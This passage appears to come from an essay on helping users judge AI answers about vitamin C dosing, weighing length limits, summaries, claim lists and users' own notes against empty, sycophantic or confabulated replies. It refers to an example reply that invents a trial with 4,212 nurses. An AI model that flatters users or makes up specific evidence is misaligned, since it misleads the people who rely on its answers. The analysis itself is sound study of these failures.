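A short answer can also be empty. "Staying well in winter is all about balance" is only eight words long, but it doesn't help someone asking how much vitamin C to take. A strict length limit might also cut the sound reply's advice to stay below 2,000 mg. Shortening replies is unlikely to solve sycophancy either. Dubois and colleagues found only a very weak link between length and sycophancy, but they asked for replies of 150 to 200 words, so we can learn little from their result about much longer ones.

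A summary could make an empty answer easier to spot. The general wellness reply, for example, reduces to "eat well and rest". However, a model that sees the user's question while summarising might add the missing dose, and the reader would then think the original answer had included it. Developers would have to check that the summary added nothing.

Software can also split an answer into separate claims. The list for the sound vitamin C reply would include a daily amount and an upper limit, while the list for the wellness reply would contain only general remarks about food, rest and individual needs. If the interface showed the list beside the question "how much should I take?", a reader could quickly see that the wellness reply gave no amount.

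But the reply with the invented trial would produce the most impressive list, with a country, a year, a dose and 4,212 nurses. An aid that rewards specific claims could make confabulation more persuasive unless it also shows evidence for each claim.

More simply, users could write down what they need, such as "a number of milligrams", before they read the answer. They could then compare the reply with that note, however pleasant the reply is to read. This would help less with an open question such as "How can I sleep better?"
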